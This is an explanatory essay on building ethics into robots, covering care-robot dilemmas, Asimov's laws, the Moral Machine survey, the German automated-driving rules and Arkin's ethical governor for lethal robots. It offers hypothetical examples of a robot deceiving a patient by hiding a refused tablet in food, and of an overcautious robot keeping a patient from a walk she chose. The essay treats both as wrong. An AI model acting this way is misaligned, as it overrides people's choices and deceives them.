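# Building ethical principles into robot software, and deciding what a robot may do unsupervised

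## What it means to build ethics into a robot

Building ethics into a robot means designing its body and software so that its behaviour around people meets moral requirements as well as technical ones. These moral requirements may concern injury, privacy, honesty or a person's right to say no. Philosophers and engineers have worked on the subject together since the early 2000s, mostly under the name machine ethics. The subject matters most for service robots, which do useful tasks for people in everyday places such as hospitals, shops and homes.

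Suppose a care robot brings a patient her medicine at eight each morning, and one morning she refuses it. The robot could put the tablets away and record the refusal, ask why, come back in an hour, or alert a nurse. The right choice depends on facts the robot may not have: what the medicine is for, what a missed dose does, whether the patient understands that, and whether she has a settled objection or just slept badly. Missing a heart drug, for example, may matter much more than missing a vitamin. Someone has to decide before the robot enters the room what its software will do with those facts. Human experts also find this hard. *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, describes a test in which five ethicists judged a machine's decisions in several fields and disagreed most about when to accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

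### The control loop, and where a requirement can enter it

A robot works in a loop. It senses through cameras, microphones and joint sensors, then interprets the raw signals as a description such as "patient awake, sitting up, has said no". It plans by choosing an action and the steps that make it up. Then it acts, by moving its motors or playing a sentence through a loudspeaker, and the loop starts again with whatever has changed in the room. Software engineers use almost the same cycle for self-adaptive systems, which adjust their own behaviour as conditions change. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, call its steps monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. In practice, a robot runs several loops at once. The one that keeps a gripper steady may repeat hundreds of times a second, while the one that picks the next errand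 may take seconds.

A designer can place an ethical requirement at five points around this loop. The lowest is the hardware. A weak motor cannot crush a hand whatever the software commands, a shutter over the camera lens protects privacy in the bathroom, and a locked drawer keeps one patient's tablets from another. The next level up is the low-level controller, the code that turns a planned movement into motor commands. The designer can make it cap speed and force, or stop the arm on unexpected contact. Both levels give strong guarantees, but they don't help with the refused medicine, because neither represents what a tablet is or what "no" means.

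The third point is a checking layer between planning and acting. This layer, which engineers call an ethical governor, compares each proposed action with explicit rules and can block the action before the robot carries it out. For example, a rule might stop the robot from offering a medicine again after the patient has refused it twice. Winfield and colleagues describe a laboratory robot with a governor, developed by Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti, that monitors a conversation between a patient and a healthcare adviser. It detects how loudly the patient speaks, when the patient stands up to leave, and when the adviser asks the patient to take a medicine. In one test scenario the robot warns the adviser that the patient's records show an earlier reaction to the drug.

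A layer that can only block actions cannot make the robot alert the nurse if the planner never proposes it. So the designer may put the requirement in the planner, where it helps to choose among the options instead of ruling some out. The planner might score each option by the harm it is likely to cause, or by how far it respects the patient's choice.

The last point of entry exists only in robots that use a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, to interpret scenes and language and to plan or control movement. Designers can give the model instructions in ordinary language, such as not to pressure a person who declines medicine and to tell the staff instead. An instruction takes a minute to write and may cover situations that no programmer listed. But it only influences the model's output and doesn't set a physical limit on what the arm can do, as a motor's maximum torque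 does.

Wherever the ethical requirement sits, it depends on the robot interpreting its inputs correctly. A rule about refusals won't be triggered if the speech software transcribes "no" as "now". Winfield and colleagues count recognizing risk among the unsolved technical problems. It is difficult because the same action is more dangerous for a frail person than for a fit one, and having a nurse in the room also changes the situation.

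### Design time and run time

Engineers distinguish design time, when people specify and program a robot, from run time, when it operates. Designers set motor limits entirely at design time. They also write a governor's rules then, but the software applies those rules at run time, to a patient the designers never met. Designers can also leave a run-time decision to a person, who either approves each action (a human in the loop) or watches and can intervene (a human on the loop).

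Autili and colleagues think that designers currently fix too much of a robot's ethics in advance. They argue that most methods treat people's ethical expectations as stable, foreseeable and much the same from one person to the next. They borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits that law, regulation and safety requirements impose, and soft ethics, the range of defensible choices within those limits. In their example of a drone that monitors the environment, airspace rules are part of hard ethics, while soft ethics covers how much the drone may disturb wildlife to get better data and how finely it may record near people's homes. The acceptable answers to these soft questions can change with the place and the season.

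For the care robot, the law on consent to treatment is a matter of hard ethics, while whether to remind the patient once or twice, and how long to wait in between, is a matter of soft ethics. Autili and colleagues propose that designers specify how the robot acquires, updates and enforces such preferences, with the preferences themselves determined at run time. Their proposal is a research agenda without a working system. They concede that this approach also makes assurance harder, because a tester who examines the robot before delivery cannot see the preferences it will have acquired a year later.

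### Rules for the people who build robots

Winfield and colleagues divide robot ethics into two branches. The larger one covers how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave, and the smaller one covers how a robot could itself behave ethically.

An influential British statement of the first kind came out of a retreat in September 2010. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which provides most of the funding for robotics in the UK, held it jointly with the country's arts and humanities council. People from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences drafted five principles there, which appeared online in 2011. Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics* stresses that the drafters wrote them to govern people, not robots. In the draft that Alan Winfield, a roboticist and co-organiser, posted for comment, they come to this:

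1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Responsibility lies with humans and never with the robot. People should design and run robots so that they respect existing law and basic rights, privacy among them, as far as practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
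4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a user should be able to tell that the thing is a machine.
5. Every robot should have a known person who is legally responsible for it.

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, by contrast, bind the robot. The drafters chose the word "tools" with care. *Principles of Robotics* (2016), the formal publication of the five principles, compares robots with knives, which people use to spread butter and to stab, and which most societies control where necessary but do not ban. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics at the retreat worried most that robots' charisma makes people eager to invest their own identity in them, and that a company or a government could exploit the resulting confusion by presenting the machine as the responsible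 party.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, finds a difficulty in the second principle. If humans are responsible and robots are not, a robot that takes over a person's work replaces a responsible agent with a machine that is not responsible. A nurse who leaves a dose untaken can explain why and answer for it, but when a robot does the same, the manufacturer, the care home or whoever wrote the rule has to explain, and the second principle alone does not show which. The fifth principle helps only with legal responsibility. None of the five principles forbids programming ethical rules into a robot, but they do imply that the people who wrote and deployed those rules remain answerable for the result.

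### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

For the smaller branch, the ethics that a robot itself carries out, researchers still rely on a classification by the philosopher James Moor. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. For example, aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot of the ground or another plane, and a cash machine checks the balance and often limits a day's withdrawals. Neither contains any principle about the value of life or property. An explicit ethical agent contains general principles, applies them to the facts of a situation and resolves conflicts between them. The fourth class, full ethical agents, is for beings with consciousness, intentionality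 and free will, and Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

After a refusal, an implicit version of the care robot would follow a fixed routine of closing the drawer, logging the time and messaging the nurse. The routine may be excellent, but its designers did all the moral thinking in advance. An explicit version would decide whether to accept the refusal by applying principles about respecting the patient's choice and protecting her health to the facts about this drug and this patient. It has a way to handle cases that nobody listed, and it can cite the principle behind a decision. But it also needs far more information, and errors can occur at more points between the principle and the act.

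Moor thought explicit agents were the right goal and implicit ones too modest. But in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) acknowledged that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A governor that looks up written rules is roughly on the border between the two. When Winfield and colleagues surveyed the field in the late 2010s, they knew of five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings. They described all five as certainly implicit and arguably explicit. They also quoted a moral philosopher who would say of one such design only that it is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration".

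A robot that can make a decision competently should not necessarily make it. Moor observes that a robot may be perfectly able to choose a person's next meal, but she may have good reason to want to choose it herself. The same applies to decisions about tablets.

### Why a safe robot can still act wrongly

In engineering, safety concerns how likely injury or damage is and how bad it would be. Ethics includes that concern along with others that can outweigh it. Suppose the patient, who is of sound mind, has refused her tablet, and the robot crushes it into her yoghurt. The drug and dose are correct, the robot's arm touches nobody, and the medicine helps her. A safety inspector would find no fault, but the act is still wrong because it overrides her decision and deceives her.

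Now suppose she asks the robot to steady her while she walks to the garden. She knows she may fall. A robot that only minimized injuries would keep her in her chair. Helping her is riskier but, on most views, right, because she values the walk and the risk is hers to take.

Some critics object that the ethical robots built in laboratories only extend the range of safe behaviour, and that "safety plus" would be a more accurate name. Winfield and colleagues reply with the example of a child who is absorbed in her phone and about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander who stops her keeps her safe, but also performs a moral act, because he foresees the harm and acts out of care for her. They admit that robots have no intentions, but argue that designers do, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This reply fits the EPSRC view of responsibility, but it also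 concedes much of the critics' point, because it attributes the ethics to the designers. "Safety plus" describes the yoghurt and garden cases less well, because a robot that minimised harm to the patient's health and weighed nothing else would go wrong in both.

### How many robots are at work

Statisticians count factory robots fairly well and other robots less well. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), an industry body, puts the number of industrial robots in operation in 2025 at a record 5 million. For service robots it reports sales, which do not show how many machines are still running. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than the year before. The federation's release, reprinted in full in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), lists 117,500 of those under transport and logistics, followed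 by hospitality and cleaning. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million robots, mainly domestic ones. These sales figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not projected to the whole industry.

Counts of humanoid robots differ by a factor of two or more. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) explains that the tally leaves out consumer and military models, and the release limits it to machines taller than 140 centimetres. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports more than twice as many. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, credits Chinese makers with 12,800, about 90 percent of the world total. The height limit probably explains part of the gap, because small humanoids sell well for shows and research.

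Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 humanoid robot shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a rival firm's estimate of about 19,100. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry figure of more than 40,000 from China alone.

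Few of these machines do the work of a care robot. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that research institutions, and companies gathering data to improve AI models, bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025. According to the federation's release, most current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, data production and research together made up more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance made up about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 and warehousing and logistics 5, which leaves at most about 3 percent for everything else. According to the firm's latest count, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), more than 16,000 humanoids were shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in nine months. The mix of uses is changing, as shops, theme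 parks and public venues supplied most of the growth.

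## Can universal ethical principles be written as code?

A company that sells the same care robot in twenty countries would prefer to write one set of ethical rules for all of them. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) presents "do not lie" as a rule that programmers can encode directly, and considers explicit rules the most practical way to apply ethics because they are clear, consistent and easy to scale. But it also considers the variety of moral beliefs around the world an obstacle to universal standards.

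Calling an ethical principle "universal" can mean three things. The principle may be true everywhere, so that it binds people whether or not they agree with it. It may be accepted everywhere, which a survey can test. Or it may be installed everywhere, so that every robot runs it. A principle can be universal in one of these senses without being universal in the others. Many societies once accepted slavery, but their acceptance did not make it right. A regulator could require every robot to run a rule that is neither true nor popular. Even a principle that is true everywhere can require different behaviour in different places. For example, a rule against humiliating patients might require first names in one hospital and surnames in another.

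The case for writing universal principles as code needs five premises:

1. Some moral principles hold for everyone.
2. People can state those principles exactly enough for a program.
3. A robot can detect the things the principles mention, such as harm and consent.
4. The robot can compute what the principles require before it has to act.
5. When principles conflict, there is a determinate answer.

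Whether any ethical principle holds for everyone is a question about whether it is true or accepted. The rest of the list is mainly about whether principles can be put into software. But doubts about whether a principle can be stated exactly or gives definite answers can also cast doubt on its truth, because a principle that nobody can state without exceptions may not be universally true.

### Asimov's three laws

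Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which first appeared in the short story "Runaround" (1942), are the best-known attempt at a universal code for machines. Robots throughout his fiction carry them. In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people, unless an order conflicts with the law on harm.
3. It must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the laws on harm and obedience.

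In "Runaround", ranking the laws fails to settle a conflict between two of them. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that shields them from the heat. They give the order casually, so it has only a weak effect on the robot. Because Speedy is expensive, its makers have strengthened the law on self-protection. A gas near the selenium can damage the robot. As Speedy approaches, the danger grows until self-protection outweighs the order, and as it retreats, the order outweighs self-protection again. The robot therefore circles at the distance where the two are equal. When the men release more gas to drive it home, it settles at a new distance. One of them finally walks out into the heat, where Speedy can see that he is in danger, and the law on harm overrides the other two.

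The laws as printed are a strict ranking, so even a careless order outranks the robot's survival. Speedy's makers turned the ranking into weights, which protects an expensive machine from careless orders but creates a point where the weights cancel out. A designer whose planner scores options must also choose between a strict ranking and weights. Speedy also failed to detect that people were at risk, because nobody had told it that lives depended on the errand. The law on harm therefore did not apply until a man put himself in danger by standing in the sun.

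The laws also leave gaps that adjusting their strengths would not fill. *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2016 seminar of philosophers and computer scientists, gives the example of a machine that can prevent either a grave harm to one person or a lesser harm to several. The law on harm forbids both outcomes but does not rank them. The word "harm" is also ambiguous. In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people comforting falsehoods because it counts hurt feelings as harm.

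The clause about inaction causes more trouble. Somebody is always coming to harm somewhere, so a care robot that took the clause literally would abandon its medicine round for the nearest emergency. It would also stop the patient from walking to the garden in case she came to harm. Deleting the clause is also risky. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), some robots have no duty to prevent harm, and a character points out that one of them could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it.

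None of this would have surprised Asimov, who needed laws that went wrong in interesting ways. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe the laws as a narrative device that Asimov never designed to let machines distribute harm among people.

### Whether any principle holds for everyone

Awad and colleagues ran the largest test of whether people around the world accept the same principles for machines. In June 2016 they launched a website, eventually in ten languages, that showed visitors a driverless car about to crash. Visitors chose between two outcomes, each of which killed one group of characters and spared another. One of the 13 dilemmas in a session was random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The software also varied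 whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did not swerve.

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. More than two million people took part, according to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (2018). For each contrast, the researchers calculated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of character than the other, as a difference in probabilities averaged over everything else in the scene. For age the difference was 0.49, which is equivalent to sparing the young about three times in four in a straight choice between a young group and an old one. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans, more lives and the young.

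The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Latin America makes up most of the Southern cluster, together with France and some places with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents were less inclined to put humans before pets and more inclined to spare women and the fit.

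Some of these differences correlate with countries' institutions. People from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. Respondents from individualistic cultures put more weight on the number of lives saved.

Most of this disagreement is about how much something matters. Clusters that differed sharply on how much age matters still agreed on which age group to favor. Among the 492,921 people who completed a survey about themselves, no split by sex, age, income, education, politics or religion produced groups with opposite preferences. Awad and colleagues think the differences, "while substantial, may not be fatal" to a shared machine ethics. That is reasonable for rules that need only the direction of a preference, but less reassuring for a planner that has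 to multiply harms by weights, because countries differ on the weights.

The method has weaknesses, several of which the researchers acknowledge. The respondents were volunteers, and they probably resemble internet users who are keen on driverless cars more than the general population of their countries. The scenarios also assume that the car identifies everyone correctly and can predict with certainty who will die, which no real car can do. Visitors also had to pick a group, so someone who thinks a car should ignore age could not record that view as a principle and could only answer inconsistently.

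Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, objects to basing law on surveys about whom a self-driving car should hit. These surveys derive from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson took people's verdicts in such cases as given and tried to explain them. The puzzle was why most people would divert the trolley but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person to save five. A survey that mainly varies who stands in front of the car misses the kind of detail that changed the verdict in the trolley cases. Still, Kirchmair does not want lawmakers to ignore a clear tendency in public opinion if a study establishes it properly.

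Even a perfect survey would only measure which principles people accept. Respondents also tended to spare executives over homeless people, and universal agreement would not make that preference a true principle. Nor does disagreement between Japan and Colombia about age show that there is no right answer. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) offers a modest candidate for a principle that might be true everywhere: if an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, that always counts against it.

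Moral disagreement matters most when someone proposes installing one code in every machine. Fisher and colleagues warn that a manufacturer who builds in one moral code may impose its own culture's morality on people with different values. The researchers behind ASIMOV, a set of safety tests for robots, decline to propose a universal constitution.

### Whether anyone can state morality exactly

Crisp's candidate identifies what counts against an act, but a robot also needs a way to decide what to do overall. Some philosophers doubt that any set of rules can supply this. In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) gives the example of kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sparing feelings is sometimes wrong, for instance because somebody else has a right that matters more. So kindness must include the ability to see when gentleness is out of place, and any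 other morally relevant fact could make it so. McDowell concludes that however carefully someone drew up a code, cases would arise in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". He argues that this would not necessarily mean people had changed their minds, because their moral outlook never had the form of a formula.

McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to question the assumption that rationality has to consist in following a principle that someone could write down. On that assumption, consistent behaviour must come from some rule, even if the person cannot state it. In the example, a man told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, but after 1000 he writes 1004, 1008. His answers up to 1000 fitted both the rule we had in mind and whatever he was doing. A finite run of correct answers therefore never proves that a mechanism inside him will produce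 the next correct one.

A computer can reliably add 2, but that reliability doesn't help much with programming a robot to be kind. The code fixes one way of applying the concept, and it is an open question whether people who understand kindness would apply it the same way in a case the robot's designers never considered.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy distinguishes two kinds of moral principle. Under an absolute principle, every act of a certain kind is wrong. A contributory principle identifies a feature that always counts for or against an act, but the overall verdict depends on how all the relevant features balance. The philosopher W. D. Ross had proposed contributory principles, which he called prima facie duties, that hold unless a weightier duty overrides them in a particular case.

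Dancy argues that even these fail, because the same feature can count in favour of one act, count against another and be irrelevant to a third. This view is called holism about reasons. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, I have a reason to believe it is blue. Moral reasons can change in the same way. A promise usually gives me a reason to act, but it may not if I have promised not to keep my next three promises. Wiping a person's brow is considerate, but the sweat on a torturer's brow gives nobody a reason to wipe it.

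Holism, if true, would be a serious problem for a robot. Suppose a planner adds 3 points for keeping a promise and subtracts 5 for causing pain. Holism implies that the size of each number, and sometimes its sign, depends on the rest of the situation.

Defenders of principles reply that reasons can vary with context in a regular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out several versions of this reply. A promise may lose its force if someone extracted it by threats or if the promised act is immoral, and a rule can list those conditions. Richard Holton's version adds an implicit clause, "and that's it", so that an act is wrong if it is a lie and no other principle supersedes the one about lying. Some principles may also have no exceptions, such as one against torturing babies for fun. Wise people who judge without consulting rules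 may still be following them, just as speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar may follow rules they could not state.

Dancy answers that the list of conditions has no obvious end, and that even a completed list would only guarantee that a reason exists, not be the reason itself. The second point matters more to philosophers than to engineers, who need the right action and can accept an imperfect theory of reasons. The unending list does matter to engineers, because although Holton's clause is short to write, the hard part of applying it is that the robot must establish that nothing else in the room is relevant.

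If McDowell is right, nobody can put all of morality into a machine. If Dancy's argument succeeds, it also undermines many principles that seem true everywhere. Both philosophers still believe that acts are right or wrong in particular cases, but they deny that such judgements require a complete set of principles. Their arguments don't address whether everyone accepts a given rule.

### Detecting harm and finishing the calculation

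Even if a principle is true and well stated, the robot still has to connect it with signals from its sensors. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue that programmers can implement general ethical terms only in a reduced form, restricted to one preferably clear interpretation. "Harm" might become a contact force above a set number of newtons, and "consent" might become the word "yes" within ten seconds of a question. The force threshold would miss harms such as humiliation, and a "yes" would count as consent even if the patient was frightened into agreeing or had not understood the question.

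Charisi and colleagues use a puzzle called Cake or Death to show that a machine may lack even basic moral assumptions. In the puzzle, an agent is unsure whether the ethical course is to kill people or to bake them a cake. The example now looks dated, since a foundation model trained on ordinary text can tell the two apart. But such a model still can't determine from a camera image facts that the image doesn't contain, such as whether a nod means agreement or just a wish to be left alone.

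Time is another limit. A robot that chooses among ten actions at each step and looks eight steps ahead has 10⁸, or 100 million, sequences to compare. If people in the room can react in three ways after each step, there are 30⁸ possible histories, about 656 billion. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) treats this growth in outcomes as a problem for theories that judge acts by their consequences. It also examines rule-based ethics, where one question is decidability, meaning whether a procedure exists that always finishes and correctly reports whether a conclusion follows from the rules.

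In practice a designer shortens the search, for example by having the robot look only two seconds ahead and consider only injuries from collisions. The robot then runs an approximation that may be sensible but is no longer the principle people agreed on. A plain rule, such as never offering a medicine again after two refusals, takes almost no time to check. Fisher and colleagues suggest that rule-based approaches might do better than calculating consequences when information and computing power are limited, and note that philosophy has no well-developed theory of morality for agents with limited resources.

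These difficulties affect installation only. A principle could be true, and everyone could accept it, although no machine could apply it in time.

### Unavoidable crashes and the German rules

Germany made an early official attempt to say how a machine should act when it cannot protect everyone's life. Its transport minister appointed a commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, with members from philosophy, law, the church, consumer protection and the car industry. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules, three of which deal directly with crashes the car cannot avoid.

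Rule 7 puts human life first by requiring cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission saw exceptions, since hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill and other property damage might cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because it is technically feasible and, in most cases, should reduce accidents the most.

Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The commission held that these depend on the actual situation, and that nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It argued that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German criminal law but may not be culpable, and that a court can weigh the circumstances afterwards. A programmer would have to turn that judgement into a general instruction beforehand, without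 knowing the circumstances.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and says that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The ban on using age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a Technical University of Munich interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, carries the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

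The commission was less clear about whether the number of people harmed should matter. It thought that general programming to reduce injuries might be justifiable if it lowered the risk for every road user equally. It compared this with vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand although it harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It also suggested that when several people are already in imminent danger, it might be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest. The members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

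Kirchmair finds these passages inconsistent and traces their influence on the German Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. The act requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It neither generally bans offsetting victims nor explicitly requires saving the larger number. A 2022 decree added that a car must not put its occupants' protection above that of other people in traffic.

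The premise that conflicts have determinate answers holds for some conflicts but not, so far, for others. The rule that people come before property is settled well enough to program, except in rare cases such as those involving a tanker. The ban on choosing by age is also settled well enough, and a designer can help enforce it by keeping estimates of age away from the software that picks the car's path. How to weigh one life against five remains open. The German experience also shows that rules can be installed in every car without being universal in other senses. The legislature could require rules in every such car on German roads without showing that people everywhere accept them, and it left out the point on which its own experts disagreed.

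### Three more modest proposals

One way to defend universal principles is to limit their number. Alaieri and Vellino's *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* cites ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert: do not kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom, deprive of pleasure, deceive or cheat; keep your promises; obey the law; and do your duty. Rules like these could plausibly be both true and widely accepted, but they can still conflict. In the paper's example, a robot that has promised to keep a secret may be unable to keep it without deceiving someone.

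Pure prohibitions conflict less than duties to act, because a machine can often obey all of them by doing nothing. That is why Asimov's clause about inaction caused so much trouble. A core code could therefore list things a robot must never do and make stopping the default. This works for a robot holding a tray of tablets, but not for a car at motorway speed or a robot supporting a patient's weight.

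The core does settle some important cases. The German commission, whose subject was cars, also considered care robots that force patients to take medicine for their own good, and judged that commands people must obey are incompatible with their autonomy. A ban on force and deception rules out crushing a refused tablet into yoghurt, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should ask again in an hour.

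A narrower proposal limits the principles to one task. Charisi and colleagues think that explicit rules suit limited domains where designers can predict the context of a decision, and they call for a minimal theory that covers the judgements a particular class of machine needs to make. A robot that delivers medicine needs rules for refusals, missed doses and mistaken identity, but not for trolley problems. SLEEC rules, of the form "when this, then that, unless...", are one format for such requirements. These rules can be useful without being universal truths, because philosophers distinguish standards, which define success, from guides, which help people achieve it. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "hold a diversified portfolio" is better advice. Similarly, a hospital ward rule can guide a robot well even if it doesn't hold everywhere. This approach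 gives up on a single code for all robots, and it is harder to sustain for a general-purpose robot that fetches medicine in the morning and minds a child in the afternoon.

Designers could also encode only what ethicists agree on. GenEth, for example, is a program that derives principles from cases on which ethicists agree. Agreement on cases is easier to find than agreement on theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that one of the main motives for views like Dancy's is that no proposed moral principles have won wide agreement. But as Fisher and colleagues point out, rival theories can recommend the same act for different reasons, and a robot may need only the recommendation.

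Agreement among experts is some evidence that a judgement is true, and weaker evidence that people everywhere accept it. But in the test that Winfield and colleagues describe, the five ethicists disagreed most about when to accept a refusal, which is a question the care robot has to deal with. A robot that encodes only the agreed cases still needs a default for the others. When someone refuses a tablet, the cautious default is to put the tablet back in the drawer and call the nurse.

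## Hand-written rules that block or require actions

Programmers can write rules by hand that forbid or require certain actions, and software then applies them at run time. If a patient refuses a tablet, for example, one rule forbids the robot to keep pressing the patient to take it, so the robot puts it back in the drawer. Another rule requires the robot to tell somebody, so it calls the nurse. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues used this approach for military robots in work they published from 2009. Researchers on care robots have since developed SLEEC rules, which spell out the exceptions to each duty.

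### Arkin's ethical governor

The US Army Research Office funded Arkin's project. According to *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012), the project started from the hypothesis that autonomous machines could eventually act more humanely in war than soldiers do. Even if they could, whether a machine should ever decide to kill is a separate moral question. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's ethical governor checks every proposed use of lethal force. They named it after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits.

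Its rules come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions, apply on every mission and supply only prohibitions. Commanders issue the rules of engagement for a particular operation, and these supply more prohibitions and all of the obligations. The software stores each rule as a record containing its type, its origin, a plain-language description, a flag for whether it is active, and a logical formula. In the rule that protects cultural property, the formula is true if the robot has identified a target with enough certainty and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

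To evaluate the formulas, the governor needs facts. One module turns sensor readings, maps and outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone", meaning the area where commanders allow attacks. It recomputes these statements each time the control software proposes an action. The governor then works through a series of conditions:

1. The mission has authorisation for lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a person has accepted responsibility.
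2. The robot has identified the target with sufficient certainty.
3. Every active prohibition is false.
4. At least one active obligation is true.
5. Some way of attacking keeps the expected collateral damage acceptable.

If any condition fails, the robot does not fire. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces so they can take the person prisoner.

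The third and fourth conditions fit into one formula. With prohibitions P₁, P₂ and so on, and obligations O₁, O₂ and so on, the governor permits force only if

(not P₁ and not P₂ and ...) and (O₁ or O₂ or ...).

An attack is blocked if even one prohibition applies, however many obligations support it, or if no obligation supports it. Unlike the makers of Asimov's robot Speedy, Arkin's team ranked prohibitions strictly above obligations and made inaction the default.

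The laws of war permit attacks on many targets that a given mission gives no reason to attack. This is one argument for requiring a robot to have a specific written obligation to use force, as well as legal permission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) add in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that this requirement helps assign responsibility, because investigators can find out who wrote the obligation and who approved it.

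The governor considers collateral damage last. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for positions from which the robot could release it and destroy the target. It discards any position that breaks a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. If that position would still cause too much harm given the target's importance, the governor tries a less powerful weapon, and if none is left it blocks the attack. A person sets the target's importance beforehand. In the prototype this was a number from 1 to 5, where 1 tolerated no collateral damage and 5 tolerated a high level. The designers made these values up for the demonstration. The search follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires soldiers to actively try to reduce harm to civilians, not just avoid aiming at them.

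Damage estimates can be wrong, so the team added a component that compares the damage observed after an attack with the forecast. It keeps a running total that the designers call guilt, although they stress that the robot feels nothing. The total can only rise during a mission, unless an operator overrides it. As it passes successive thresholds, the software disables the weapons, starting with the most destructive. This safeguard works only after somebody has been hurt. In one simulation, an aircraft forecast no civilian harm, but its bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building, which raised the total.

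### The responsibility advisor and the override

The responsibility advisor is a program that an operator must complete before a mission. It first checks the operator's identity, authorisation and training date. The operator then picks a mission that a commander has approved and confirms its obligations one at a time. Each obligation is shown with news reports of relevant cases. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

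During the mission, an operator can override the governor, changing a refusal to permission or permission to a refusal. Arkin and colleagues define the final permission to fire as the exclusive OR of the governor's verdict and the override, so it is true when exactly one of the two is true.

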